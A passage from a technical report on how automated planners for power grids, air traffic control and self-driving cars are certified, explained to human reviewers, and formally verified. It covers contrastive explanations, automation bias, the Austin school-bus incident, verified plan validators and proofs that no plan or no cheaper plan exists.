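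On a grid, the difficulty is that the data changes every day. An authority could approve an optimiser's code in January, but the schedule it produces for a day in April will depend on that day's demand forecast, line ratings and assumptions about each plant. Even perfect traceability can't show that a requirement was sensible. The NATS flight-plan software, for example, was following its design when it shut down in 2023.

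For learned systems, EASA's guidance extends traceability from code to data. The developer specifies the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, documents the training, tests the trained model on unseen data, and checks that the installed version behaves the same way. Authorities generally expect the model to stay fixed after that, so retraining it means repeating much of the work. The weak point is showing that the data are representative. A data set with thousands of examples of school buses could look complete but include few in which the car seems to be blocking the bus.

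With a safety case, the developer does not have to trace each weight, because any relevant evidence can support a claim. However, approval then depends more on the reviewer's judgement and persistence. The table compares the main regimes.

| Planner and place | Who approves it | Main evidence | When | After a software change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars, EU (and UN Regulation 185, once in force) | National approval authority | Safety case or equivalent documents, audit, tests | Before sale | New consent if the change affects what the authority approved |
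| Self-driving cars, Britain (planned for 2027) | The government | Evidence of driving as safely as a careful and competent human | Before use | The government can change or withdraw the authorisation |
| Self-driving cars, US federal rules | The manufacturer | Self-certification, with no standard for driving decisions | Mostly afterwards, through crash reports and recalls | No approval |
| Self-driving cars, California | Department of Motor Vehicles | Safety case and test miles | Before deployment | New application only for listed changes, such as new roads or higher speeds |
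| Separation tools for controllers, EU | EASA | Traceable requirements, code and tests | Before use | Provider assesses each change, and the authority may review it |
| Flow planners, EU | Usually the service provider | Its own statement of compliance | Before use | Same as for separation tools |
| Flow planners, US | FAA, which also operates them | Its own safety assessment | Before use | The FAA assesses the change itself |
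| On-board collision avoidance | Aviation authority | Proof that the unit matches the published standard | Before use | New approval for major changes |
| Grid scheduling and contingency software, North America | Nobody certifies the algorithm | Logs showing that the operator assessed the grid and kept within its limits | During operation | Operator's own tests, plus security checks |

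## How plans are explained, and whether human reviewers catch bad ones

Many safeguards around automated planners depend on a person being able to tell whether a plan is good. The time available for this may range from two minutes for an air traffic controller to two years for an accident investigator. Airline passengers and electricity customers never see the plan but are affected by it. All of these people may want to know why the planner produced that plan, but they need different explanations and have different legal rights.

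### Who has a right to an explanation

Operators need explanations most urgently, because they can still stop the plan. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that state its accuracy and known limits. Under Article 14, the person in charge must be able to understand what the system can't do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The Act also expects that person to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Neither article requires the system to give a reason for each recommendation. Both articles apply to high-risk grid systems from December 2027.

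EASA's guidance for aviation comes closer to requiring an explanation. It asks developers to give users relevant and understandable information about how the system reached its result, at a time and level of detail that suit the task. Pilots must follow a TCAS collision-avoidance advisory at once, with no time for an explanation, so they have to learn the reasons for it in training.

People affected by a plan have much weaker rights. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles them to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them, such as refusing a loan. But the article excludes critical infrastructure, including electricity supply and road traffic management. It doesn't cover self-driving cars or air traffic systems either, because it applies only to the uses listed in Annex III. Magazzeni also cites EU data protection law, which gives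 people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but a power schedule contains little personal data. There is some logic to excluding electricity supply from Article 86, since a unit-commitment program doesn't make decisions about particular households. In practice, the exclusion leaves people to rely on regulators, courts and official investigations.

Investigators depend on what the system recorded. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires cars to log when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These logs can establish whether the person or the software was driving, but not what other manoeuvres the planner considered. For that, an investigator needs the state estimate, the predictions, the candidate trajectories with their scores, and the exact software version. With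 all of these, an engineer can rerun the planner and examine its decisions. Under EASA's guidance, developers should record enough data for this kind of reconstruction.

### Asking for the alternative

People who ask why a planner did something usually have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. All but 11 began with "why", and about 90% compared the plan with an alternative. The most common question, asked 75 times, was why the plan included a certain action at all.

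Magazzeni summarises a 2017 paper he wrote with Maria Fox and Derek Long, which proposed a way to answer such questions. He calls it "quick (and useless)" to reply that the planner's heuristic gave its choice a better score. A useful answer shows that following the user's suggestion would either leave no valid plan or produce one no better than the original.

Krarup and colleagues turned this into software that works with any planner that reads a standard version of PDDL. If Π is the planning model and φ is a condition that expresses the user's alternative, the software builds a restricted model Π × φ. Every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for Π, and it satisfies φ as well. Applied to the foggy airport described earlier, where five flights compete for one landing every ten minutes, the procedure would run like this:

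1. An airline dispatcher asks why flight B lands at 10:00 and not flight A.
2. The software turns the question into a constraint: A lands at 10:00.
3. The same planner solves the problem again with this constraint.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model.
5. The dispatcher sees both plans with the differences marked. B now circles for ten minutes, and the cost rises from $2,400 to $3,000.
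6. She accepts the answer or asks another question, about either plan.

Her next questions could get quite different kinds of answer.

| Question | Added constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why does B land before A? | A lands at 10:00 | The plan costs $600 more |
| Why does E land last? | E lands at 10:20 | C and D land later, and the cost stays at $2,400 |
| Why can't all five land by 10:30? | No landing after 10:30 | No plan exists |

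The second answer shows that the planner had no reason to put E last, so the airline could fairly ask for a different order. The third answer, "no plan exists", doesn't tell the dispatcher what is in the way. To explain that, some optimisers can search for a small set of constraints that can't all be met together. Here, five flights need to land before the deadline, but there are only four landing slots.

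A planner may find no plan simply because it ran out of time. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about standard test problems and gave the planner three to six minutes for each. It failed on 86 of them, and the researchers could not prove that any of these was impossible. An operator who reads "no plan found" as "your idea can't work" would sometimes be wrong. When the planner did find an answer, it typically took less than four seconds longer than the original plan had, but the worst case took almost two minutes longer. That delay would be acceptable the day before a power schedule takes effect, but it would use up nearly all the time a controller has after a short-term conflict alert.

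The alternative can also look worse than it is. If the user asks why the plan leaves out an action, the planner may insert that action and immediately undo it, which satisfies the constraint but wastes time. Magazzeni gives an example with two planetary rovers. A user asks why one rover does all the work, and the software requires the other to do something. To rule out pointless activity, it must then require the second rover to contribute to the goal, and the planner finds no plan. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the planner will use the suggested action purposefully.

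Sometimes the user's alternative is better than the original plan. In one test problem, about trucks and hoists moving crates, a random question led the planner to a schedule about a third shorter than its first. The question adds a constraint, and adding a constraint can't improve an optimal plan, so a better result shows the reviewer that the planner's search had missed the optimum.

### When the user and the planner have different models

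If the dispatcher doesn't know about the fog, she expects two landings every ten minutes and no delays, so the whole plan looks absurd to her. She could ask a dozen contrastive questions before discovering the cause. Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues proposed a more direct method in 2017, called model reconciliation. The software looks for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that makes the plan optimal in the corrected model. Here it only needs to tell her that fog will halve the landing rate between 10:00 and 11:00. If she also has the wrong gate for flight E, the software doesn't mention it, because the gate has no effect on the plan.

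To do this, the software needs a description of what the user believes, which is hard to obtain. Krarup and colleagues do without this description and only require users to share the planner's vocabulary, such as the names of actions and objects.

Model reconciliation addresses a weakness of contrastive explanation. The replanned alternative comes from the same model as the original plan, so any mistake in the model affects both. If the fog forecast is wrong, the software will still report that the dispatcher's plan costs $600 more, with no error in its arithmetic. Stating the forecast lets her object that the fog has already lifted, in which case the planner's model needs correcting. A system that only corrects the user would miss this error and could persuade an expert to give up a correct belief.

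### Constraint prices and causes

A grid optimiser can supply one kind of explanation, the price of each constraint, with almost no extra work. In the town with two lines, an operator can see from the $40 price of N-1 security why the expensive local plant is running. Most constraints have a price of zero, so even on a large grid an operator may need to look at only a few.

As the version with a 70 MW minimum showed, these prices can mislead when a plant has to be either on or off. In that case, a contrastive question gives the right answer if it asks how the plan would change without the N-1 constraint. The optimiser would switch the plant off and the hourly cost would fall from $5,800 to $3,000, so security costs $2,800 an hour.

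Driving decisions depend heavily on what other people do, so neither a price nor a single alternative explains them very well. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) simulate many ways events could have unfolded from a moment before the decision, then look for which differences correlate with a change in the car's decision.

In an invented set of 100 simulations, the car behind the parked van passes the van in 45 of the 50 runs where the oncoming car is far away, and in 5 of the 50 where it is close. It passes in 25 of the 50 runs with a pedestrian on the pavement and in 25 of the 50 without one. The software would report that the car passed because the oncoming car was far away, and would not mention the pedestrian. The method needs a simulator but no hand-drawn diagram of causes, and it can work with a planner whose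 inner workings are unreadable. If the simulated drivers behave unrealistically, the method may identify the wrong cause.

In a user study, people rated these explanations about as highly as good ones written by other participants, and the explanations increased their trust in self-driving cars. Greater trust helps only when the car's decisions are good, and ratings like these don't measure whether people would notice a bad decision.

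### Whether the explanation matches the computation

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the planner's output. Constraint prices are faithful because they come from the same calculation as the schedule. Contrastive explanations are largely faithful too, since the original planner produces the alternative plan and a validator checks it. A sentence generated by a neural network, such as the plain-language outputs of Tesla's driving network, may not be faithful, because it can sound right without having influenced the decision.

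Project Bluebird explicitly requires its controller programs to explain their plans. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* includes the claim that the programs can do this "with sufficient accuracy and fidelity". On the display, coloured circles mark the "relevant aircraft" that influenced a decision. What counts as relevant differs between programs, so the framework requires separate evidence for each program.

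*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how two such agents, Falcon and Hawk, work. Falcon, an optimiser, first looks for the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector. It identifies the aircraft in the way of that path, then the aircraft in the way of those, and optimises all their paths together. The aircraft it marks are therefore the ones included in the optimisation. Hawk, which follows rules, marks any aircraft that might come too close to the selected one. It chooses only the next instruction and does not plan further ahead. Controllers can look at its past instructions and judge whether they are consistent with a longer plan, but they might then rely on a future step that Hawk has never computed.

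Engineers can test such markings by removing a marked aircraft from the simulation and running the program again. If the instruction never changes, the marking was misleading. They can also remove an unmarked aircraft, which should make no difference.

Another Bluebird prototype, Mallard, records each predicted conflict with its type, the strategy chosen from a ranked list and the resulting change of plan. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) gives an example in which Mallard's display shows a conflict about 13 minutes away, where one aircraft will descend through another's path. That leaves a controller enough time to read the reasons. The researchers propose using the display to train controllers and check the program.

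### What users do with explanations

Krarup and colleagues tested their software by asking 20 volunteers, among them engineers, students, a chemist and a copywriter, to understand a plan for two warehouse robots. Ten people saw the original plan and the replanned alternative side by side, with the differences coloured and the costs highlighted. The other ten saw the same two kinds of plan without these aids. The first group asked an average of 5.1 questions and the second 3.7. Median satisfaction with the explanations, on a five-point scale, was 4 in the first group and 3 in the second.

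Both groups could ask contrastive questions, so comparing the groups mainly measures the value of good highlighting. The study measured satisfaction but didn't check whether satisfied users made better decisions. Several participants still wanted to know the rules behind the plan, which they couldn't learn from comparing two plans.

The largest of these experiments with working controllers came from MAHALO, a European research project. Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they supervised a program that proposed a new heading for one of two converging aircraft. They could accept the advice, adjust it or choose another solution.

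The researchers varied how the advice was produced and how much explanation came with it. The advice imitated the individual controller, imitated the group, or came from an optimiser that ignored controllers' preferences. The lowest of the three levels of explanation showed only the new heading, the middle one added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest also added text stating how far apart the aircraft would pass.

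More explanation had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded, and the trend was towards less acceptance. One of the Italian scenarios shows why. The optimiser aimed for 7.7 nautical miles between the aircraft. With the fullest explanation, controllers who usually left about that distance made a median change of zero. Those with other habits, who could now see exactly what they disagreed with, changed the distance by a median of 2.6 miles.

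This is a good result for explanation, though it might disappoint a developer who wanted controllers to accept the advice. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help users make an informed decision, which may be to refuse. However, the optimiser's advice kept aircraft well beyond the 5-mile minimum separation in every scenario. Controllers were rejecting advice that didn't suit them, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught dangerous advice.

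Personalised advice did better in some scenarios and worse in others. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they based the personalised advice on patterns in the earlier session. Most controllers had been inconsistent, turning a different aircraft or leaving a different distance between aircraft when the same conflict came up again. This is discouraging for model reconciliation, which needs a usable model of the person. An earlier experiment that Westin and colleagues describe avoided the problem by giving 16 controllers disguised replays of their own solutions. The controllers accepted this advice more often and faster than other advice. Acceptance therefore partly reflects familiarity, and a planner that copied a controller's bad habits might be accepted often.

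Experts can also use explanations to find faults. Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon direct simulated traffic. In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and the controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another, they couldn't understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. Falcon's display showed complete plans for every aircraft, but one controller called it "a lot to interpret".

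Understanding the programs did not make the controllers trust them. Their trust fell when they saw a mistake repeated, and they could distrust safe behaviour if it did not meet their professional standards. The paper doesn't report how many controllers took part and describes its findings as preliminary. It is still more informative about safety than a satisfaction score, because the controllers identified specific mistakes and the reasons for them.

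*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied software that helps pilots compare airports. The pilots mostly wanted to know how the information fitted what they intended to do, and were less interested in how the AI worked. Five valued being able to change the criteria behind a recommendation. This resembles adding a constraint and replanning, except that the pilot does it to get a better plan and the explanation is a by-product.

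### Automation bias

Human reviewers can accept a machine's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that studies of aviation and monitoring tasks have found both. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

The evidence for automation bias in experts is weaker than many warnings suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the answer and good reason to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the few studies that found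 bias under such conditions found much less of it. Controllers and grid operators are experts with a great deal at stake, so results from online workers probably overstate their bias.

In daily work, though, bad plans are much rarer than in most experiments. Suppose a planner makes 10,000 recommendations and 10 of them are dangerous. A good reviewer rejects 8 of the dangerous ones, but also 2% of the sound ones, or about 200. Only one in 26 of her rejections is correct. If she hears afterwards how each case turned out, she will learn that the planner is nearly always right when they disagree, and she may begin to defer to it, which is sensible for most recommendations but disastrous for the few dangerous ones.

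The acceptance rate can't reveal this problem, because a reviewer who accepts 98% of plans might be catching most of the dangerous ones or none. SMART's acceptance figures have the same limitation.

Less is known about grid operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls GridOptions, a tool used by the grid company TenneT, one of the first AI-based decision aids in a grid control room. The tool offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and the operator keeps full control. Choosing between plans takes more thought than approving one, but if the same faulty model produced all the plans, they may all contain the same mistake. The paper adds that such tools still need measures of their own uncertainty, which could help operators decide which plans to check more closely.

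*Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* criticises such tools for giving one-way recommendations and context without real collaboration. Users have rated GridOptions highly, but their ratings reflect how pleasant and useful the tool is, not how often operators reject a bad plan.

### The remote assistant in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles drove past the bus on its side of the road.

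The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published this preliminary account in March.

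Waymo had finished updating its software almost two months earlier, after the school-bus recall, and this time the car did stop. It would have been safer with no human review, or with a slower reviewer. Of the four ways a decision can go wrong, this was an error in the state estimate, and a person had introduced it.

The wording may have made a mistake easier because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The published account doesn't include what the assistant could see, how long they looked, or what the car's software had determined about the stop arms. Without these facts, it would be unfair to blame the failure on carelessness.

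A wrong "No" sent the car past children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have held up an empty car until the bus left. Waymo could therefore let an assistant's answer keep the car stopped, but never release it while the car's own sensors detect a stop arm. It could also ask a second person before the car moves. If each assistant were wrong once in 500 answers and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 250,000. But they would be looking at the same camera images, so a view that misled one could easily mislead the other.

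### When human review helps

The Austin case is an argument against this form of review, but there are good reasons to keep people involved. A reviewer who catches only half of a planner's dangerous recommendations still halves the number that go ahead, provided she adds few errors of her own and the developers don't become less careful because she is there, as Uber's developers did before the 2018 crash.

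People also make different mistakes from machines. Four of the pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* said AI could help correct human errors, for example by pointing out a good airport the crew doesn't know well. People can also correct the model when they have information it lacks. A local air traffic manager knows who has gone home ill, and the analyst at MISO in 2003 knew about a line outage that was missing from the estimator's data.

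Remote staff are useful after an accident, when the car's usual plans no longer apply. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Reviewers get better as they see more of how the planner behaves. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed and interviewed British controllers and trainees, and describe trust as something controllers build and maintain through everyday work. A controller who has watched Hawk misjudge slow catch-ups twenty times will look for that fault the next time. A controller who first sees a program on the day it goes live lacks this knowledge, and an on-screen explanation can replace only part of it.

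Employers can also measure how well their reviewers do. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to measure how many their staff miss and to keep the staff used to finding some. A grid company or air traffic service could similarly mix known bad plans with good ones in its training simulator to measure how many bad plans its operators catch, how many good ones they reject, and whether an on-screen explanation improves either number.

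## Proving that a plan, and the model behind it, is correct

People reviewing a plan may overlook a bad step, but a program can check every step, and some of these checks amount to mathematical proofs. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) distinguishes three things researchers try to verify: the plan, the planner program and the planning model. A proof about the planner covers every plan it produces, whereas a proof about a plan covers only that plan. Both kinds of proof take the planning model as given, so neither can reveal a mistake in it.

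### Why checking is cheaper than planning

A plan validator is a program that checks plans. It starts from the initial state, confirms that the first action's preconditions hold, applies that action's effects, and repeats this for each later action. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds. For a plan of 20 actions with five preconditions and five effects each, this takes about 200 small steps.

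Finding the plan can be far harder. If 40 yes-or-no facts describe the state, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible states. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and that every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

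Longer plans take more work to validate, and a few problems have only very long plans. Moving 30 discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, takes more than a billion moves. Plans for restoring a feeder are short, so engineers can use an untrusted planner and check its plans with a small, trusted validator. If a plan passes, it is correct for the model, no matter how the planner found it.

### A feeder that the plan overloads

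Suppose a fault leaves customers with a demand of 5 MW without power. A neighbouring feeder has a rating of 10 MW and carries 7 MW. The restoration plan closes the switch between them, which the model describes like this:

- **Preconditions.** The switch is open, the neighbouring feeder is live and the fault is isolated.
- **Effects.** The switch is closed, the customers have power and the feeder's load rises by their demand.

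The validator accepts the plan because all the preconditions hold and everyone has power at the end. But the feeder now carries 12 MW, 20% more than its rating, and its protection may cut off both old and new customers. If an engineer adds the precondition that load plus new demand must not exceed the rating, the validator calculates 7 + 5 = 12 MW and rejects the same plan.

Another switch might divide the customers into groups of 3 MW and 2 MW. A plan that restores only the larger group brings the feeder to exactly 10 MW and passes. It could still fail in practice, even though the validator's arithmetic is correct, because the demand figure may be too low. Fridges, heaters and air conditioners tend to start together after an outage. If the group draws 4.5 MW instead of 3 MW for the first half hour, the feeder carries 11.5 MW.

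### Proving the validator correct

The best-known validator, VAL, has checked plans in the International Planning Competition since the early 2000s. Its C++ code contains many optimisations for speed, which make it hard to compare with the definition of PDDL. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL accepted some incorrect plans and crashed on some correct ones. INVAL, a slower validator designed to follow the definition more closely, went into an endless loop on some correct plans. Accepting an incorrect plan is worse than failing on a correct one, because a validator is meant to catch incorrect plans.

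Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore built what they believe was the first formally verified plan validator. They used Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. They defined a valid plan mathematically, wrote a fast validator separately, and proved that the validator always agrees with the definition. Isabelle then generated the program from the verified version. It ran much faster than INVAL and was competitive with VAL.

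People still have to read the definition and decide whether it matches what PDDL means. The definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines in Isabelle, compared with 224 in VAL and 163 in INVAL, although the comparison is rough because the tools support different features. The researchers also proved theorems that would probably fail if the definition were wrong, such as one stating that a well-formed plan never produces a state containing undeclared objects. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2020) published the definitions and checkers in *AI Planning Languages Semantics* for others to use.

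Validation is more complicated when a plan's actions take time and overlap. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended the verified validator to such plans. In its example with two lifts, a lift's door must stay closed while the lift is moving. Whenever an action starts or ends, the validator checks its preconditions and the conditions of every action still running. It also rejects simultaneous changes that interfere with one another. On the feeder, this would rule out closing two switches at the same instant if both relied on the same 3 MW of spare capacity.

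Hill and colleagues took another approach, in which the plan includes its own proof. They translate the plan into a function in Agda, a programming language that can also check proofs. The function's type specifies what must be true before the plan runs and what will be true afterwards, so a plan with an unmet precondition fails to compile. Engineers could load the checked, compiled plan onto a robot.

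Proofs about whole planners are much rarer. In 2020, Hill and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner. Abdulaziz and Kurz, in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, verified one important step, the translation of a planning problem into a logical formula that a general-purpose solver can handle. They used their verified translation to test a leading planner and found that it sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed. A plan validator can't detect this error, because there is no plan to validate.

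### Proving that no plan exists

If a planner wrongly reports that no plan exists, customers could go without power for hours while a crew drives out. To show that no plan exists, a planner can output a certificate, a proof that a separate program can check. One type of certificate describes a set of states that no plan can leave.

For example, suppose that all 5 MW of customers are behind one switch, that the model includes the feeder's rating, and that no action reduces the feeder's load. The certificate can be the set of all states in which the customers have no power and the feeder carries at least 7 MW. The checker confirms three facts:

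1. The initial state is in the set.
2. No action leads out of it. Closing the switch requires a load of 5 MW or less, which no state in the set has.
3. No state in the set satisfies the goal.

Therefore, no plan exists, even if the rest of the network has a trillion possible states. If an engineer adds an action that moves some of the 7 MW to a third feeder, the second check correctly fails, because a plan may now exist.

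Certificates are not always this short. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, explain that certificates of unsolvability can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas a plan is usually short and serves as its own certificate. Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert developed unsolvability certificates that stay short for large classes of classical problems. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* provides a checker for them, proved correct in the theorem prover Lean.

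Wang and Abdulaziz present a system for planning problems in which actions take time. A verified program translates each problem into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A fast, unverified tool then searches the network and produces a certificate, which a verified checker tests. Within 30 minutes per problem, the system proved 75 of 397 test problems unsolvable. The unverified tools they compared it with proved between 2 and 146 unsolvable, though the best tool's answers are less trustworthy than the system's.

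Users must still trust several parts of the system, including the program that reads the PDDL file and the one that fills in its action templates. The proofs and code run to about 43,000 lines. According to the paper's current version, AI models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that deal with numerical quantities. This matters less than it would for ordinary software, because Isabelle checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. But a person must still check that the theorem states the right thing.

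### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

A plan's validity doesn't show that it is the cheapest. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, certify this by adding the cost so far to each state. In the airport trip from the beginning, the claim would be that no plan costs less than €13. The certificate lists these combinations of place and cost:

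- at home, having spent €0 or more
- at the station, having spent €3 or more
- at the airport, having spent €13 or more

The proof does not need the timetable. The traveller starts at home with €0 spent, which is on the list. Taking the bus to the station brings the total to €3 or more, and taking a taxi there brings it to €12 or more. The train from the station to the airport adds €10, bringing the total to €13 or more. A taxi all the way costs €60. Every action therefore leads to another combination on the list, and no combination on the list puts the traveller at the airport for less than €13.

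In Dold and colleagues' method, the planner records its reasoning as it searches, a technique called proof logging. It writes each fact as a pseudo-Boolean constraint, an inequality over variables that are 0 or 1. The checker accepts only a few kinds of step, such as adding two constraints, or dividing one and rounding up. For example, dividing 2x + 2y ≥ 1 by 2 and rounding up gives x + y ≥ 1. A bug in the planner can make the proof fail, but it can't make a correct checker accept a false claim.

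Dold and colleagues prove that logging slows a standard search method by no more than a constant factor, but they don't measure that factor. The available measurements come from other fields. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports that producing 14 GB of certificates for a mathematical problem increased the running time from 1 hour 54 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes. Checking times vary widely. In *PBLean* (2026), one checker verified a proof in under a second, while another took about 200 seconds because it also turned the proof into a theorem that mathematicians can use in later work.

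Proof logging has become routine elsewhere despite this overhead. According to *The Refutation Gap* (2026), the main annual contest for logic solvers has required proofs in its main track for about a decade. Certificates also exist for the mixed-integer programs that schedule power plants. A grid operator could probably accept a doubling of the running time if the solver normally finishes early, but not if it uses all the time available.

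A certificate may also leave out an important step. In the set-theory problem, it covered each of the 38 subproblems but not the division into subproblems. *RPX* (2026) can certify how two versions of a mixed-integer model are related, but engineers must check separately that the model matches its written specification. Rounding causes a smaller problem. A solver that allows an error of a millionth accepts a load of 10.0000005 MW on the 10 MW feeder, but an exact checker rejects it. The excess is too small to affect the feeder, but somebody has to choose a tolerance for the checker.

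### Searching the model for unsafe plans

Engineers can also check whether a planning model allows any unsafe plan. They state a safety property, such as "no feeder exceeds its rating", and run a model checker, a program that searches the reachable states for a violation. On the first feeder model, it would find the 12 MW overload, even though the model has no precondition about ratings. This works best if someone other than the model's author writes the property, since the author may forget the rating in both the model and the property.

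Some model checkers can also plan. In *GRAVITAS*, Bride, Dong and colleagues (2019) used one to plan survey missions for a simulated underwater vehicle. They also describe how the same tool can check that the model produces no plans that lead to undesired events.

In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) argue that ordinary model checking raises false alarms because it ignores the planner's goal. In their example, a diver must photograph an underwater cave and return to the surface. The diver can carry four oxygen tanks and uses one for each swim and each photograph. The model checker finds that a diver who enters with one tank and swims to the first cave will drown. But that sequence doesn't include a photograph, so no planner with this goal would return it. An engineer who changes the model to remove the false alarm could make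 it needlessly restrictive.

Their method looks only for unsafe plans that also reach the goal. It blocks all further actions once the goal is achieved, then asks the model checker to test

p′ = ¬(F¬p ∧ Fg),

where p is the safety property, g is the goal and F means "at some point". A sequence that violates p′ breaks the safety property and still reaches the goal. With the full goal, the model checker Spin and the planner MIPS-XXL both searched the diving model exhaustively and found no unsafe plan.

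When the goal was only to take the photograph, however, both tools found a plan in which the diver uses one tank to swim in and another to take the photograph, then drowns. Shrinah and Eder dismiss this result because a proper goal includes returning to the surface, but it shows that the model is safe only if the person setting the goal remembers to include the return. A precondition requiring the diver to keep enough oxygen for the return would protect against this mistake.

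Shrinah and Eder also measured how many states the tools examined in artificial models of about a million states. When an error came before the goal, their method examined more states than ordinary checking because it had to continue from the error to the goal. When the model contained no error, Spin examined fewer states with their method because it could stop at the goal, but MIPS-XXL examined more once the goal was over three steps away because the added safety condition made the model more complicated. These counts show that the method is feasible, but they don't measure how long it would take on a real network.

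Each run covers one initial state and one goal. A network with 40 sections has 40 possible single faults and 780 possible pairs of faults, so engineers would need 820 runs for each pattern of demand. The method also assumes that the planner never adds unnecessary detours to a plan. Many planners do add them, and a detour could pass through an unsafe state that the check did not cover.

### Why no proof can show that a model matches the world

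A proof shows what follows from its assumptions. The assumption that a feeder can carry 10 MW, for example, is about the cable, its surroundings and the weather, and only measurements can support it.

Engineers can test the model against records of past operations. For each recorded switching operation, they compare the load the model would have predicted with the measured load. In the feeder example, records of earlier outages could show that the 3 MW group really draws 4.5 MW at first. Before the Iberian blackout, a similar comparison might have shown that some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the grid operator's schedule assumed.

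If 200 past operations all came within 5% of the prediction, engineers could be about 95% confident that larger errors occur in less than 1.5% of similar cases. They could also lower the rating in the model by 5% as a safety margin. But the records only include actions that operators chose, in conditions that occurred. If operators have always kept the feeder below 9 MW, the records contain no direct evidence of what happens at 10 MW.

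### Verifying learned policies

A learned policy has no list of steps to validate in advance, so a proof must cover every state the policy could reach. Marcel Vinzent, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues at Saarland University have developed a method for verifying neural-network policies. It uses predicate abstraction, which groups states according to whether a few conditions, called predicates, are true in them.

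In an invented example, a feeder starts with a load of 1 MW. Whenever the load is 9 MW or less, a policy closes the next switch to add another 3 MW of customers. The load rises to 4, 7 and then 10 MW, where it stays, within the feeder's rating.

The single predicate "the load is at most 10 MW" divides the states into two groups, safe and overloaded. For each pair of groups, a solver checks whether the policy could move the system from some state in one group to some state in the other. Here the policy could move it from safe to overloaded, because it would raise a load of 9 MW to 12 MW. This is a false alarm, since the load never reaches 9 MW, so the method adds predicates to separate the states that caused it. Separating 8 and 9 MW from the other loads isn't enough, because the policy could reach them from 5 and 6 MW, and could reach 5 and 6 MW from 2 and 3 MW. Proving that this very simple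 policy is safe takes six more predicates.

Scaling is the main difficulty. With n predicates there can be 2ⁿ groups, and each possible move between groups requires a check on the neural network, similar to those Reluplex performed on the collision-avoidance networks. The published experiments by Vinzent, Hoffmann and colleagues use small networks on benchmark problems such as stacking blocks and sliding tiles. These problems are much simpler than driving a car, where the network takes in camera video and no short list of predicates describes the scene.

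### Continuous motion, uncertainty and other people

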